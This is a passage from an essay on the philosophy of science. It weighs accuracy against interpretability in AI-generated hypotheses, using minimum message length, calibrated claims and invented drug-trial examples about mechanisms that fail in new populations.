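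Their other example, that Kepler's elliptical orbits were less accurate than Ptolemy's system, is wrong and counts against their argument. Kepler's orbits predicted the positions of the planets much better, so in that case the simpler structure did not reduce accuracy.

How much accuracy is simplicity worth? King describes one way to calculate this, called minimum message length. It measures how many bits it takes to state a model *M* and then the evidence *E*, given the model:

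*I*(*M*, *E*) = *I*(*M*) + *I*(*E* | *M*)

A simple model shortens the first part, and an accurate model shortens the second because it leaves less of the data unexplained. The best model has the shortest total length.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The last column assumes ten times as much data of the same kind, so the second part is ten times as long.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total | Total with ten times the data |
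|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 9,820 |
| Complex model | 300 | 750 | 1,050 | 7,800 |

This method ranks the simple rule above the complex model when there is little data, even though the simple rule is less accurate, but ranks the complex model well ahead when there is ten times as much. So it doesn't justify always preferring simple models, and a scientist with a very large dataset would need another reason to choose one.

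Simplicity also depends on the language used for the description. Naming dimension 217 takes only a few bits if everyone has the program that computes it, but far more if the message has to include the program. A person may therefore not understand a description even if it is short.

Researchers often don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. King suggests that an AI scientist could combine several models to make predictions and search separately for a compact law to explain and test. The news site could do the same, using its most accurate model to pick headlines while its analysts test the hypothesis about surprise. Named variables reduced accuracy on some tasks but not others, and this approach would avoid most of that loss.

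### A drug that works for an unknown reason

Suppose an AI system proposes a drug, a large randomized trial finds that it halves deaths from a disease, and nobody knows how it works. Doctors could prescribe it under all of these positions. People who trust tests would accept the trial. Heidari and Mohseni would label the finding verified but not yet understood. King's formal version needs only a drug, a dose, a type of patient and a death rate, all of which the trial has already defined. The claim is also about as simple as a medical claim can be.

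The disagreement is about whether to spend money on explaining how a drug works when the same money could pay for testing another one. This would be hard to settle in general, because the answer depends on what people want to do next. Doctors who will give the same dose to similar patients can manage without knowing the mechanism. A chemist who wants to design a better drug needs to know what this one does in the body, and so does a doctor who wants to predict how it will interact with other treatments.

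In the meantime, scientists need to be careful about what they claim. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that every result come with two statements, the claim the evidence supports and the stronger claim it doesn't. For this drug, the evidence supports the claim that it reduces deaths in patients like those in the trial, but not that it does so by blocking a particular protein.

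This rule is especially useful for AI-generated hypotheses because they often include a proposed mechanism, and a successful test of the drug can seem to confirm the mechanism too. KIRA6, for example, inhibited leukemia cells, but the experiments did not show which protein was responsible. The rule takes almost no effort to follow, and people who disagree about the value of understanding could all adopt it.

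### A hypothesis that fails in a new population

Li treats the population as part of the claim, so a trial in one country doesn't by itself support a claim about patients in another. That is correct, but it doesn't help a doctor in the other country decide whether to prescribe the drug.

Suppose a different drug works only in people who have an enzyme that activates it. With the drug, 50% of those people recover. Everyone else has a 10% chance of recovery, and so does anyone who doesn't take the drug. In the country where the trial took place, 80% of patients have the enzyme, so the recovery rate with the drug is

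0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

In a second country, only 20% of patients have it:

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

The benefit over no treatment falls from 32 percentage points to 8. (All these numbers are invented.)

A doctor who knows only the trial result will expect 42% and see 18%, with no way to tell whether the dose, the patients or a bad batch is responsible. If the doctor also knew about the enzyme, they could have predicted the 18% from a survey of how common it is. They could also test patients for the enzyme and give the drug only to those who will benefit.

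People who trust tests can reply that the second country should run its own trial, which is reasonable when trials are cheap and a failure does little harm. But if patients can differ in ten yes-or-no characteristics, they fall into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, and nobody can run a trial in each one. Doctors who know the mechanism can tell which of the ten characteristics to check.

A predictive model might learn the pattern from patient records without any hypothesis about enzymes, but only if the records include the enzyme or something closely related to it. King also warns that a model that has found a real cause may look the same as one that has found an accidental regularity when both are tested on data like their training data. The difference may appear only when conditions change, which is when doctors most need the prediction.

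This case gives the best support for Heidari and Mohseni's argument that understanding helps people correct failures. Vinuesa and colleagues go further, writing that only a mechanism makes it possible to predict what happens under new conditions. That is too strong, because an unexplained correlation may also hold in a new population, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

A wrong mechanism can be worse than none. A doctor who wrongly believed that the drug's effect depended on age would confidently give it to the wrong patients. So a mechanism must pass its own tests to provide the benefit, even if it plausibly explains a successful prediction.

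Clear, simple variables don't keep a hypothesis from failing either. The hypothesis linking Republicans to the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was easy to understand, but it failed when Democrats held the majority.

King's standard addresses this problem, since a good mechanism should identify the conditions under which the relation fails. Evaluators could add a question to their forms that asks raters to name a group or setting where the hypothesis should not hold, and to explain why. In the drug example, the answer is people without the enzyme, and in the phrase example it might have been a Congress with a Democratic majority.

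If raters can't answer the question, the hypothesis may still be worth testing, but people should test it again before relying on it in a new setting. The question would add only a few minutes to each rating. Unlike a score for clarity, the answer is a prediction, so a later experiment can show whether the raters understood the hypothesis as well as they thought.
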